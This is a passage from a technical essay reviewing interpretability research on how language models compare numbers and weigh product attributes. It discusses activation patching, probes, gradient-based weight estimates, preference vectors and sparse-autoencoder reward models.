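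Copying more of the activation can make the result worse. When the entire layer-13 activation at the second number was copied, the model got the first digit of the expected answer right in 98 percent of trials but the whole number in only 11.5 percent. In one example, 33 had replaced 70, and the patched model wrote 30. The copied activation evidently carried the final zero of 70 along with its magnitude. Patching the whole activation at a price token could also move the price's digits along with its magnitude.

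Most of the directions in the table come from distributed alignment search, a procedure that adjusts a direction until swapping the component along it gives the desired answers. The procedure can overfit. One fit to 16 training examples succeeded on all of them but on only 69 percent of new ones, so the researchers used 128. Refitting u from a different starting point gave nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.99) and the same success rate, 94 percent.

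The procedure also went wrong at the second number, where the direction it found partly encoded which number was larger instead of the size of the second number. The researchers therefore took v₂ from the main axis of variation in the activations. A search for a price direction that trains on the model's recommendations could likewise find a direction that encodes whether a product is winning the comparison instead of its price.

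Hindupur and colleagues ranked all 37,888 neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 by their estimated effect on the answer. Twelve, six from each layer, were in the top 20 both when the first number differed and when the second did. The researchers then copied the v₁–v₂ plane between runs as before, but froze these 12 neurons at the values they had without the patch. This made the patch much less effective, so much of its influence must pass through these neurons. The experiments show one path that can change the answer, but the model may have others.

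In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced in detail how GPT-2, a much earlier language model, decides that one number is greater than another. They found structured number representations and suspected that the model used them, but wrote that "our experiments struggle to prove this causally". El-Shangiti and colleagues later found a linear subspace that does affect models' comparisons, but did not trace how the models use it. The Qwen work links geometry to computation by following the numbers from their directions to the neurons that compare them.

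### Three numbers

When Qwen compares three numbers, it seems to check whether each number after the first is the largest so far and store the result along a direction in layer 15. For 40, 70 and 20, the result is yes at 70 and no at 20. For 60, 10 and 30, the result is no both times, so the first number, 60, is the largest.

At the third number, head 14 again brings in the first number and head 18 brings in the second. All three sizes are then available at one position, each along its own direction. Just before the answer, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the winning number. Hindupur and colleagues don't know how it finds that position, but they suggest that the model may check the results in reverse order, starting from the last number, and stop at the first yes.

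The evidence for three numbers is weaker than for two. When the first or second number differed between runs, patches at the third number's position almost never changed the model's answer, so the researchers instead measured how far the logits moved. The proposed mechanism is still an interesting candidate for longer lists of products, because a model that records only the "best so far" discards information about how the earlier options compared with each other.

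### What a product choice adds

Deciding which headphone to buy is harder than identifying the cheaper one, which is close to the task Qwen solved. The smallest added difficulty is that buyers prefer lower prices but higher ratings. The same answer direction could serve for both attributes if later layers used it with opposite signs, but Hindupur and colleagues studied only the maximum, so their results don't show whether Qwen does this.

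The model also has to match each of B's values with A's value for the same attribute. In the headphone prompt, A's price, rating and battery life all come before B's price, so a head that just attended to the previous number would compare B's price of $130 with A's battery life of 30 hours. By B's battery life, there are five earlier numbers, whereas the question in the maximum task contains only one.

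Units are another problem. If prices and ratings both followed a logarithmic scale, the gap between $90 and $130 would be log(130/90), or about 0.37, and the gap between ratings of 4.4 and 4.6 would be about 0.04. The price gap would be more than eight times as large as the rating gap on this scale, but it is only twice as large when each gap is divided by its attribute's range. Later layers would have to correct for this difference, and the correction would be part of the weight. Real product values also differ from the numbers in the experiment, where the two numbers in a prompt always had the same number of digits and different first digits. The prices $90 and $130 have different numbers of digits, and the ratings 4.4 and 4.6 share a first digit.

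The largest difficulty is accounting for the trade-off between attributes. Qwen's answer direction encodes which number is larger but not by how much, so it can't supply the difference dᵢ that the linear model multiplies by a weight. Suppose headphone A's price rises from $90 to $129. A is still cheaper than B, so a signal for "A is cheaper" stays the same. But with the weights used earlier, the contribution of price drops from +0.60 to +0.015, the margin goes from 0.45 to −0.135, and B becomes the better choice. A model that passed on only which product has the larger value for each attribute would not reflect this change.

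Some shopping agents may do something like that, since the ones Cherep and colleagues tested responded only modestly to the size of a gap. But other models' choices vary with the size of a price difference, so at least in those models some graded quantity must reach the output. The v₁–v₂ plane contains such a quantity, because it still holds both sizes before the neurons reduce them to a winner. A product-choice circuit might take the graded difference directly from such a plane.

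### Attributes that overlap inside the model

A model may mix price with rating, although the account so far assumes that it keeps them separate. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) asked four Llama and Qwen models for facts such as the area or population of a place and trained a linear probe on each attribute. They then applied each probe to activations from questions about the other attributes. A probe trained on the year people started work predicted their birth years more accurately than the probe trained on birth years did.

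Some overlap is unavoidable, because people who were born later also start work later. To see what remains after accounting for such real correlations, Takagi and colleagues used partial correlation. For a price probe whose readings might also follow ratings, the formula is

r(reading, rating | price) = [r(reading, rating) − r(reading, price) × r(rating, price)] / √{[1 − r(reading, price)²] × [1 − r(rating, price)²]}

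Suppose the probe's readings correlate 0.9 with price and 0.6 with rating, while price and rating correlate 0.5 with each other. If the readings were related to rating only through price, their correlation with rating would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The actual correlation is 0.15 higher, which gives a partial correlation with rating of about 0.40 after controlling for price, so the probe is responding to rating as well as to price.

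In Llama 3.1 8B, population interfered with the probe for area more than area interfered with the probe for population. The probe trained on population had a partial correlation above 0.7 with population after controlling for area, and below 0.3 with area when the researchers applied it to questions about area. The probe trained on area had a partial correlation below 0.6 with area and above 0.4 with population. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models encode the better-known attribute more strongly and mix the less familiar one with it. If that holds for products, price might contaminate a direction for battery life more than battery life contaminates a direction for price.

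Contamination can affect interventions too. Takagi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinzerling and Inui in which changing the activations for one numerical attribute also affected others. Steering along a supposed price direction might therefore also change what the model computes about ratings, and the shift in the choice margin would then combine the effects of price and ratings.

Irrelevant numbers in the prompt can also affect a model's answer. When Takagi and colleagues placed solved examples about other people or places before a question, the models' answers moved towards the average of the numbers in those examples. The effect was larger with more examples and in smaller models. The values that probes read inside the models shifted in the same direction, but less of this shift reached the answer in larger models.

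These experiments tested recalled facts. In a product comparison, the model can look up each value in the prompt, which may keep its representations of the attributes more separate. Takagi and colleagues also didn't find one subspace that represents every numerical attribute the same way. Their results are a reason to test whether a price direction responds to rating, but they don't prove that it will.

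### How models judge two texts

Researchers know more about what happens inside a language model when it judges which of two answers to a question is better, a task developers often give these models. Like a model choosing between two products, the judge has to weigh several qualities and return a letter, but here the qualities are implicit in the text.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, patched activations in 41 open judges. The median depth at which a patch could first flip the verdict was 58 percent of the way through the layers. With the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to activations from intermediate layers, they could read the verdict only from about 91 percent of the way through. Between those depths, the activations already affect the verdict in a form that the logit lens can't yet read as "A" or "B". Qwen's comparison of two numbers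 also takes place around the middle of the network, but the tasks are too different for the similar depth to mean much.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which examined multiple-choice questions in the language model Chinchilla, points out that a model must both determine the correct option and identify its letter. A shopping model likewise has to turn "the first product" into "A", whereas Qwen only had to repeat the winning number. A component that affects the choice margin may therefore process only letters, not prices.

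Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to separate evaluation from answer format. They had five open models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judge one text at a time. For each task, they traced one circuit for a rating from 1 to 5 and another for a label such as "Yes" or "No". The two circuits shared a set of components in the middle and later layers, which they call the Latent Evaluator. Separate components, mostly attention heads in late layers, then turned the shared judgement into a number or a label.

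Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the two formats share an evaluator by taking the evaluator's activations from a prompt that led to a five-star rating and inserting them into a prompt that would otherwise lead to a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, the label became positive in at least 99 percent of cases on four of the five tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did so in no more than 25 percent of cases on any task tested. They attribute most of the failures to the late formatting components, but acknowledge that the evaluator may work differently in the two formats. The evidence for a shared evaluator is therefore strong in Qwen2.5-7B and mixed elsewhere.

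If product choice works the same way, the model might give each product an overall score and choose the product with the higher score, without comparing any attribute directly. Finding a direction for overall quality wouldn't then be enough to determine the weights, because we still wouldn't know how much of the quality came from price and how much from rating.

A decodable score may also have little to do with the model's decision. On a benchmark in which the better-looking answer is the worse one, Mukherjee and Sitaram's judge models agreed with human labels 45.6 percent of the time. Probes trained on the same models' activations reached 84.6 percent, or 68.6 percent after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. In *Represented but Not Used*, Aghzal (2026) reports a similar gap in agents that act over several steps, where the values of possible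 actions are linearly decodable even when the agent chooses a worse one.

### A partly traced trade-off

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) appears to be the closest published work to a traced choice between competing attributes. Bianco and Shiller told Gemma-2-9B-it to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise its points, with each number worth that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would bring a described amount of pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The choice margin is the logit for "2" minus the logit for "3", and a shift in it shows how the description competes with the extra point.

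A linear probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first layers, though a simple count of the words in the prompt also largely separated them. Within the first 16 of 42 layers, the only ones examined, intensity was easiest to decode in the middle and later layers. Adding a pain–pleasure direction to the activations shifted the margin, with the largest effect at the attention output of layer 14. No single attention head accounted for this effect, which seems to be spread across several heads, unlike the copying in Qwen, where one head stands out.

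This experiment traces only one side of the trade-off, because the points for each option never changed. It therefore couldn't isolate a direction for points or find where the model combines points with pain. Gemma also avoided option 3 almost completely whenever pain was attached to it, so there was little chance to observe a gradual trade-off between points and pain. The researchers fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts, so the probe results may not carry over to new ones.

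None of this work has traced the combining step for products. Sun and colleagues measured how models trade price against quality but left finding the circuits responsible to future research. In one experiment, they placed eight example problems about other products, without answers, before a neutral product choice. The models chose the premium product 74 percent of the time when all eight examples described purchases for pleasure, compared with 49 percent when all eight described practical purchases. The circuits must therefore use context from well before the two products, but it isn't known whether that context changes the weight on price, the weight on quality or the final margin.

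It is also unknown whether models compare attributes one by one or score whole products, but the order of the prompt can be used to test this. If a model scores whole products, its activations at the end of A's description should already encode A's overall appeal, before B appears. If it compares attribute by attribute, its activations at B's price should encode the price difference, before B's rating or battery life appears. A model could do both, in which case researchers would have to use patching to measure how much each contributes to the answer.

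## Estimating the weights from activations

Whether a model scores each product as a whole or compares one attribute at a time, it ends with a choice margin that responds to price. A researcher can measure this response in the activations without knowing which of the two the model does. The simplest method multiplies two vectors, one for how price changes an activation and one for how the activation changes the margin. Other methods train a probe to predict how much the model values an option, add up gradients between two prompts, or describe options by named directions. No published study appears to have used any of these methods to obtain a full set of product weights. The closest work covers models' choices between tasks or between states of the world, people's choices between films, and models trained to grade answers.

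### A gradient times a shift

If g is the gradient of the choice margin at an activation x, and vᵢ is the shift in x over one full range of attribute i, the sensitivity described earlier gives an estimate of the internal weight:

wᵢ ≈ g · vᵢ

To measure the shift for price, the researcher runs pairs of prompts that are identical except for A's price, subtracts one activation from the other and scales the difference to the full price range. In the headphones example that range is $200, so a change from $90 to $190 covers half of it and the researcher doubles the shift. The researcher gets the gradient from backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train models, which computes the slopes for every number in x in one backward pass through the network. The shift and the gradient both vary from prompt to prompt, so multiplying them for each prompt and averaging the products is safer than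 averaging the vectors first.

Suppose the activation had only two numbers and the gradient were (2, 1), so that the margin rises by 2 per unit of the first number and by 1 per unit of the second. If a full range of price shifts the activation by (−1, −1), the margin changes by 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −3. With suitable shifts for the other attributes, the same sum reproduces the weights used earlier for the headphones:

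| Attribute | Shift v | Weight g · v | Variation a linear probe recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | (−1, −1) | −3 | 35% |
| Rating | (1.5, 1) | +4 | 63% |
| Battery life | (0, 1) | +1 | 14% |
| Colour | (1, −2) | 0 | 88% |

Colour moves the activation further than any other attribute does, but it doesn't affect the model's choice. It raises the activation's first number by 1, which adds 2 to the margin, and lowers the second by 2, which subtracts 2.

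The formula assumes that the whole effect of price passes through x. This is certain only at the final position after the last layer, because the model computes the margin from that vector alone. But g · v at that position is just the change in the margin, so it matches the revealed weight even if the researcher doesn't understand how the model works. An estimate from an earlier layer may miss part of the effect, but a close match there is much more informative.

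It also assumes that the shift is due only to price. Changing "$90" to "$190" adds a digit as well as $100. The same problem comes up in a discussion of *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of a model that grades answers. An edit meant only to shorten an answer can also remove its final punctuation, and the model may respond to that. Averaging over many different prices helps with the added digit, but not with conclusions the model draws from the price. Buecheler and colleagues cite evidence that changing a price in an otherwise identical prompt can change what a language model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. If a model takes a high price as a sign of good sound, the shift for price includes some inferred quality. The revealed weight includes it too, so the two could agree perfectly without either one measuring only the model's dislike of a higher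 price.

### Why a good probe does not give a weight

The last column of the table shows how well a linear probe could predict each attribute from the two numbers, assuming that the four differences vary independently and equally widely and that nothing else affects the activation. The probe for colour is the most accurate, although colour has a weight of 0. Price has a weight of −3, but its probe recovers only about a third of the variation in price. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so all four probes might work almost perfectly, even though the weights would still be −3, +4, +1 and 0.

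Information is decodable if some function of the activation recovers it, so decodability depends only on the activation. Whether the model uses the information also depends on what the later layers do with it, which g measures. Someone who has trained a probe has learned about v but not yet about g.

The probe's coefficients don't give the weight either. The probe multiplies the activation by these numbers to read off an attribute, and they change with the attribute's units. They also point in a different direction from the shift that the attribute causes in the activation. In this example, the colour probe has coefficients of about (0.27, −0.31), whereas colour moves the activation along (1, −2). The directions differ because the probe is fitted to minimize interference from the other attributes.

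This can seriously mislead a researcher when steering. Suppose they add enough of the colour probe's direction to the activation to raise the probe's reading by one full range. This step, about (1.63, −1.83), raises the margin by about 1.4, whereas a real change of colour would leave the margin unchanged. The researcher would wrongly conclude that colour has a weight, because the step also moved the activation in ways that resemble a change in price or rating.

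### When the response is curved

Because gradients are local, a curved response can make g · v badly wrong. Suppose the price of headphone A has no effect up to $200, much as Kireyev found with hotel prices for two small models, and the margin then falls steadily by 3 logits between $200 and $250. The gradient gives a price weight of zero at $90 and −12 at $225, because a fall of 3 over a quarter of the $50 to $250 range scales to 12 over the whole range. The actual effect of price over that range is −3.

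Integrated gradients, an attribution method, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path between two prompts. If x₀ is the activation with A at $50 and x₁ the activation with A at $250, then

effect of price = (x₁ − x₀) · (average of g on the straight line from x₀ to x₁)

If the activation changes linearly with the price, four samples along the line correspond to $75, $125, $175 and $225. They give weights of 0, 0, 0 and −12, which average −3.

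With enough samples, the total equals the difference in margin between the two activations. The researcher could also find that difference by running the model with each activation in place. The method is useful because it divides the difference among the numbers in the activation or, with suitable changes, among attention heads or neurons. *Matryoshka attribution*, a 2026 paper on attributing outputs to a model's representations and weights, compares integrated gradients with a simpler gradient score and with methods that learn which components to mask.

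However, the shares depend on the path, and a straight line may not be the right one. In the Qwen circuit for comparing numbers, the activations for different numbers lie along a curve. No price may produce the activations halfway between those for $50 and $250, so the gradient there may have little to do with how the model treats real prices.

Taking the gradient of the margin instead of P(A) avoids some of the curvature. The gradient of P(A) multiplies every weight by P(A) × (1 − P(A)), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Every attribute therefore looks nearly irrelevant whenever P(A) is close to 0 or 1.

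### Probes for the value of an option

A value probe predicts how much a model favours an option from the activation the model computes when it reads about that option:

û = p · x + b

Here û is the predicted utility, p is the probe's list of coefficients and b is a constant. To get an attribute weight, the researcher changes one attribute of the product and records the change in û. If moving price across its full range shifts the activation by v, the price weight is p · v. This has the same form as g · v, but g comes from the model's own later layers, while p comes from a regression on the model's past choices. The result is therefore a weight in the probe's prediction, and it is the model's weight only if the model's choice depends on the same quantity that the probe predicts.

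The probe also reads one option at a time, so its prediction for headphone A is the same whether B costs $95 or $250. A researcher can often guess the model's choice correctly by subtracting the prediction for B from the prediction for A, but this doesn't show that the model itself computes a difference, or where it might do so.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, trained probes of this kind on models' choices between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that

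P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. Linear probes learned to predict both numbers from activations recorded while a model read one outcome on its own. The probes predicted the models' choices better in larger models and from deeper layers, and in the largest models they came close to the utilities fitted directly to the choices. These results show that a model's valuation of an outcome is decodable. They don't show that the model consults it when choosing. When Mazeika and colleagues wanted to change a model's preferences, they retrained it on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly.

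Another part of their work shows how to get from overall utilities to trade-offs. They varied only the quantity N of some good X and fitted

U(N) = a ln N + b

with a separate a and b for each good, then solved for the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this method GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The utilities came from choices, but the same procedure would work on a probe's predictions. A researcher could vary the price of one headphone, plot û against it and find the change in rating that offsets a given rise. This would give an exchange rate that a curved response doesn't spoil.

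### The preference vector in Gemma and Qwen

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tests whether the probe's direction can change a model's choices as well as predict them. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B chose between tasks that they would then carry out, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story. These choices reflected the model's own preferences about what to do, whereas a product recommendation depends on what suits someone else. It is not yet known whether the same direction plays any part in recommendations.

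The researchers drew 6,000 tasks from chat logs, instruction sets, maths competitions, and collections of harmful or ethically difficult requests. The probe predicts each task's fitted utility from activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task. The researchers call the probe's coefficients the preference vector.

| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
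| Same, for topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Change in choice probability from steering | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A probe could reach such correlations without detecting any preference. If a model tends to choose maths, a probe that detects maths will predict its choices. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on a text encoder, a model that turns text into vectors and makes no choices. This probe predicted the utilities less well, especially for new topics.

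They also changed the preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When they added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the change in the probe's score for tasks about that subject correlated about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. In a harder test, they altered one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, for example from a fascination with talks on AI to boredom with them. Of 50 tasks, the one related to that sentence had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. The score therefore depends on the preferences described in the prompt, not just on the type of task.

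The estimated weights could change with the shopper, because the shift v can vary with the prompt even though the probe's coefficients p stay fixed. If a prompt mentions that the shopper is short of money, the same $40 might push a product's activation further down the preference vector, and p · v would give a larger price weight.

How widely this method applies depends on how well the vector works in new contexts. The researchers wrote prompts that gave Gemma six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an "evil" character, and measured each persona's choices. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's, and a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would do no better than that at predicting them. The probe trained on the assistant reached +0.243 on activations recorded under the evil persona. For every pair of personas,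 a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the correlation between the two sets of utilities.

Still, 0.243 is far below 0.867. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas" in its conference abstract, but the later text claims only that some preference information transfers. When the researchers trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's parameters instead of describing it in a prompt, the transfer disappeared, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other. A value probe trained on one version of a shopping model may therefore be useless on a retrained version.

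### What steering adds to a correlation

To test whether the vector affects choices, the researchers added it to Gemma's layer 23 activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. As the vector's strength went from −6 to +6 percent of the activations' average size, the probability that Gemma chose the task where the vector was added rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The study used 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. The researchers chose the 6 percent limit after seeing the results.

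Steering a single task had about half the effect, and the effect was asymmetric. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could make Gemma reject it every time, but adding the vector helped only a little. The researchers suggest that Gemma already assigned high value to most harmless tasks, which left little room for an increase. This kind of saturation also makes gradients misleading. A weight measured by making a good product slightly better could be much smaller than one measured by making it worse.

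The same procedure hardly worked on Qwen, even though the probe predicted utilities better there than on Gemma, so an accurate probe didn't guarantee a direction that could control the choice. At a strength of 5 percent, the choice probability changed by 0.06, about a fifteenth of the change in Gemma. Strengths up to forty times as large raised the change to no more than 0.17. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen may still use the information the probe detects. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, and earlier work suggests that this makes steering with a single direction less effective.

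The researchers removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations at every token and had it choose again. Its choices stayed the same in 98 to 99 percent of pairs, and removing a random direction changed more of them. So Gemma can choose without the vector, even though pushing the activations along it can decide a choice. Either other directions carry the same information, or deleting one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter.

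There are other predictive directions. When the researchers deleted the first one and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted new tasks of the familiar kinds almost as well. It failed on topics left out of training, which suggests that the later probes were picking up facts about particular topics. A researcher who tested a product probe only on more headphones couldn't tell whether it had found a general direction or a topic-specific one. The direction also depends on the training data. When the researchers left out one of the five sources of tasks and refitted everything, the new vector had a cosine of only 0.705 with the original.

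The experiments also suggest roughly where the comparison happens. Steering on the task tokens worked in layers 17 to 26. The researchers then copied activations from the end of one prompt into a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. Copying a single layer flipped more than half of the choices when the layer was between 28 and 34, and almost none when it was before 25 or after 34. So Gemma seems to evaluate the tasks at the tokens that describe them and store the resulting choice at the end of the prompt a few layers later.

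The activation there partly encodes the position of the option to choose. In one set of trials, the patch flipped about 84 percent of choices. When the researchers replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, it still flipped about 31 percent, which suggests that the activation partly encodes choosing the second option, whatever that option is. A gradient taken at this point in a product comparison would mix information about the products with information about which slot to choose, so the researcher would have to average over both product orders here as well.

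### Named dimensions

A value probe gives one number for a whole option. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) split that number into named parts. They studied people's choices using a frozen text encoder, so their method estimates human preferences and doesn't explain a language model's decisions.

A language model first reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one. It condenses these reasons into ten or fifteen dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends. One dimension for films is emotional depth, which runs from "Emotionally Neutral" to "Highly Emotional". The language model then compares many pairs of options, judging which option in each pair is higher on a dimension, and a logistic model turns these judgments into a score for every option. Finally, a linear regression finds the direction vₖ in the encoder's space that best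 predicts the scores.

If δ is the encoder's vector for option A minus its vector for option B, a person's choice then follows from

margin = θ₁(v₁ · δ) + θ₂(v₂ · δ) + …

This is the linear model of choice again, with weights θ and a plain-language label for each contribution.

Two experiments tested the method, one with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and one with 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well the fitted weights predicted a choice left out of the fitting. Some participants only made choices, while others also saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could keep, remove or correct each inference. They made corrections on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love".

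| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named directions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding feedback by keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback by correcting them on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named directions helped in both experiments, and feedback helped in three of four cases. In the other case, participants kept or removed inferences about films. They preferred the profile that used their feedback, although it predicted their choices no better than the one without it. People's approval of a description of their preferences is therefore weak evidence that its weights are right.

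The ten directions covered only about 15 percent of the variation between options in the encoder's space, but they predicted choices at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation. Evidently, most of the differences between two descriptions have little to do with which one a person picks, just as colour in the two-number example moved the activation furthest but had no weight.

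A researcher could adapt the method to a shopping model by replacing people's choices with the model's choices and the encoder's vectors with the model's activations. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention the second replacement as future work. They also generated dimensions for wines, including acidity, sweetness and oak, but ran no choice experiment on them. The adapted method would be limited because it would still estimate each θ from choices, which gives revealed weights on directions inside the model. Whether the later layers use those directions would still depend on g.

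### Splitting a reward into features

Developers train reward models to score answers and use the scores to train chat models. Each training example is a pair of answers, one of which someone preferred. The difference between the two rewards takes the place of the choice margin in the logistic formula, so dividing that difference among named features is the same problem as dividing the choice margin between two products among their attributes.

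The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build one into the reward model itself. They cut a Llama-3 model off at its middle layer, pass the last activation through the autoencoder and compute the reward as

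r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where z is the strength of a feature and w is a weight learned from preference data. There are sixteen times as many features as numbers in the activation, but only about 0.3 percent of them can be active at once. For two answers, the reward difference is

r_A − r_B = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ,A − zⱼ,B)

and every term belongs to one feature. The gradient with respect to the features is simply the list of weights, the same everywhere, so the trouble with curved responses doesn't arise in this last step. It can still arise earlier, where the model turns text into feature strengths.

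The feature names, which GPT-4o wrote after reading passages that activated each feature, are less exact than the arithmetic. Feature 58353, labelled "Calculations and programming", has a weight of +0.000801. The weight alone shows only that the feature raises the reward. The size of the effect also depends on how strongly the feature is active, which is another form of the problem of attribute ranges. Changing a weight changes how the model scores answers with that feature, but not other answers. The researchers tested this on a set of safety features and found that rewards shifted a lot for the targeted answers and little for others.

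This design gives the clearest weights of any method here because its builders forced the reward to be a weighted sum. A chat model that recommends headphones wasn't built that way. Nor are features the same as attributes. A lower price might activate one feature for bargains, another for cheap materials and a third for small numbers. If Δzⱼ is the change in feature j over a full range of price, the price weight would be the sum

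w_price = Σ wⱼΔzⱼ

which is g · v in the autoencoder's coordinates. Nobody could find it by looking up a single feature called "price".

Other work starts from existing models. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looked for the features that most raise or lower the reward in a model with 7 billion parameters. One reader objected that some of these features seemed superficial, such as one that penalises web addresses. Interventions suggested that the model did respond to them, so the finding may be accurate and the model's preferences superficial, and there would be more reason to doubt a decomposition that produced only sensible reasons.

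*SparseRM* (2025) selects features of a chat model that separate preferred from rejected answers and trains a small scoring model on them. On a test of truthfulness with Gemma-2-9B, only four of the ten strongest features had descriptions directly related to judging whether a statement is correct, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks". The other six may predict the preference because they tend to occur alongside true or false statements, without being reasons for it. *SAFER* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to safety and tests whether its features affect what a reward model learns by using them to corrupt or clean the training data.

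*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* comes closer to reading the preferences of a chat model. It trains probes on sparse features of a model that has learned from feedback, then compares the feedback the probes predict with the feedback the model received. A mismatch can show that the model learned something other than what its developers rewarded. Like value probes, however, these probes estimate an overall signal.

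Researchers can also estimate the preferences of the people who supplied the feedback. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, then estimates which differences predict the human choice. The paper found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while the annotators of two other datasets disliked them. Fitting separate weights for individual annotators improved the predictions. A chat model trained on all this feedback may not end up with the weights of any one group, so analysing the feedback can't replace measuring the model's own weights.

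Features that predict a preference can also change with the wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that reward models often reverse their preference between two answers after a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and suggests that they rely too heavily on such features. Shopping models also change their rankings after such paraphrases. If the cause is the same, a shift v measured on one phrasing of a product description will include some features that another phrasing doesn't activate, and the weight calculated from it will hold only for the first phrasing.

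## Testing whether an internal weight drives the choice

An internal weight calculated from one set of prompts should predict what the model will do on others. Researchers can check this with four tests, ordered from weakest to strongest. First, the weight should predict the model's choices between new products. Second, it should predict how the choice changes when researchers edit one attribute in the prompt. Third, it should predict how far the margin moves when they change the activation but not the prompt. Fourth, removing the part of the activation that carries the attribute should remove that attribute's influence and leave the others intact. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes levels much like the first three tests for models that control robots.

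### Predicting new choices

For the first test, the researcher uses the estimated weights to compute the margin for pairs left out of the estimate, then compares it with the margin the model produces. Sampled letters are a poor measure of the weights' accuracy because, when P(A) is 0.61, even perfect weights would predict the sampled letter only 61 percent of the time.

The new pairs also need trade-offs. If the cheaper headphone had the better rating and the longer battery life in most of them, almost any weights with the right signs would pass. The original pair is a harder test because A is cheaper but B has the better rating. Weights of −3, +4 and +1 give a margin of 0.45 in A's favour, while −1, +6 and +1 give −0.15, which favours B.

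Passing this test shows only that the activations contain information that correlates with the choice. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites an experiment on medical triage in which a model's activations separated hazardous cases from others with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four kinds of intervention failed to make the model act on that information.

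### Editing one attribute

Suppose the researcher cuts the price of headphone B from $130 to $90 and changes nothing else. With the prices equal, the margin should fall from 0.45 to −0.15 and P(A) from about 0.61 to 0.46.

One correct prediction could be luck, so it is better to try a range of prices. If B costs p dollars, the weights predict

margin = 0.015 × (p − 100)

P(A) should therefore be about 0.39 at $70, exactly 0.50 at $100 and about 0.79 at $190. If the model represented only which product is cheaper, P(A) would instead jump at $90, where the prices are equal, and change little on either side.

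If the revealed weights correctly predict the margin after the same edit but the internal weights don't, the error is in how the activations were read. A price effect larger than predicted suggests that price also influences the choice through a path the researcher didn't measure. A smaller effect suggests that the estimate includes information that later layers ignore or cancel. If both sets of weights mispredict the margin, the error is more likely in the assumption that attributes add linearly. The model may respond to price only above some threshold, or treat equal prices as a special case. Like the revealed weights, these comparisons need to be averaged over both product orders.

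### Changing the activation

The second test treats everything between the prompt and the answer as a black box. For the third, the researcher leaves B's price at $130 and adds to the activation the shift that a cut to $90 would have caused. In the two-number example used earlier, a full range of price shifts the activation by (−1, −1) and the gradient is (2, 1). The price cut is worth a fifth of the range, so the shift is (−0.2, −0.2) and the margin should fall by

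2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6

Half the shift should lower it by 0.3. The amount of change matters as well as its direction, because many large pushes will move a choice in the expected direction. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* applies a similar standard, scoring steering by how closely it reproduces the effect of a real change to the input.

The researcher has to run the model with the altered activation, because the gradient estimate alone can be wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with the effects of actual patches in two robot-control models. In one model, the correlation was 0.089, too small to distinguish from zero. The researcher also has to measure the change in the margin, not just in the probe's reading. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the features most closely aligned with a probe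 changed the probe's reading considerably, but it changed the model's true-or-false answers far less than removing features that the model also uses.

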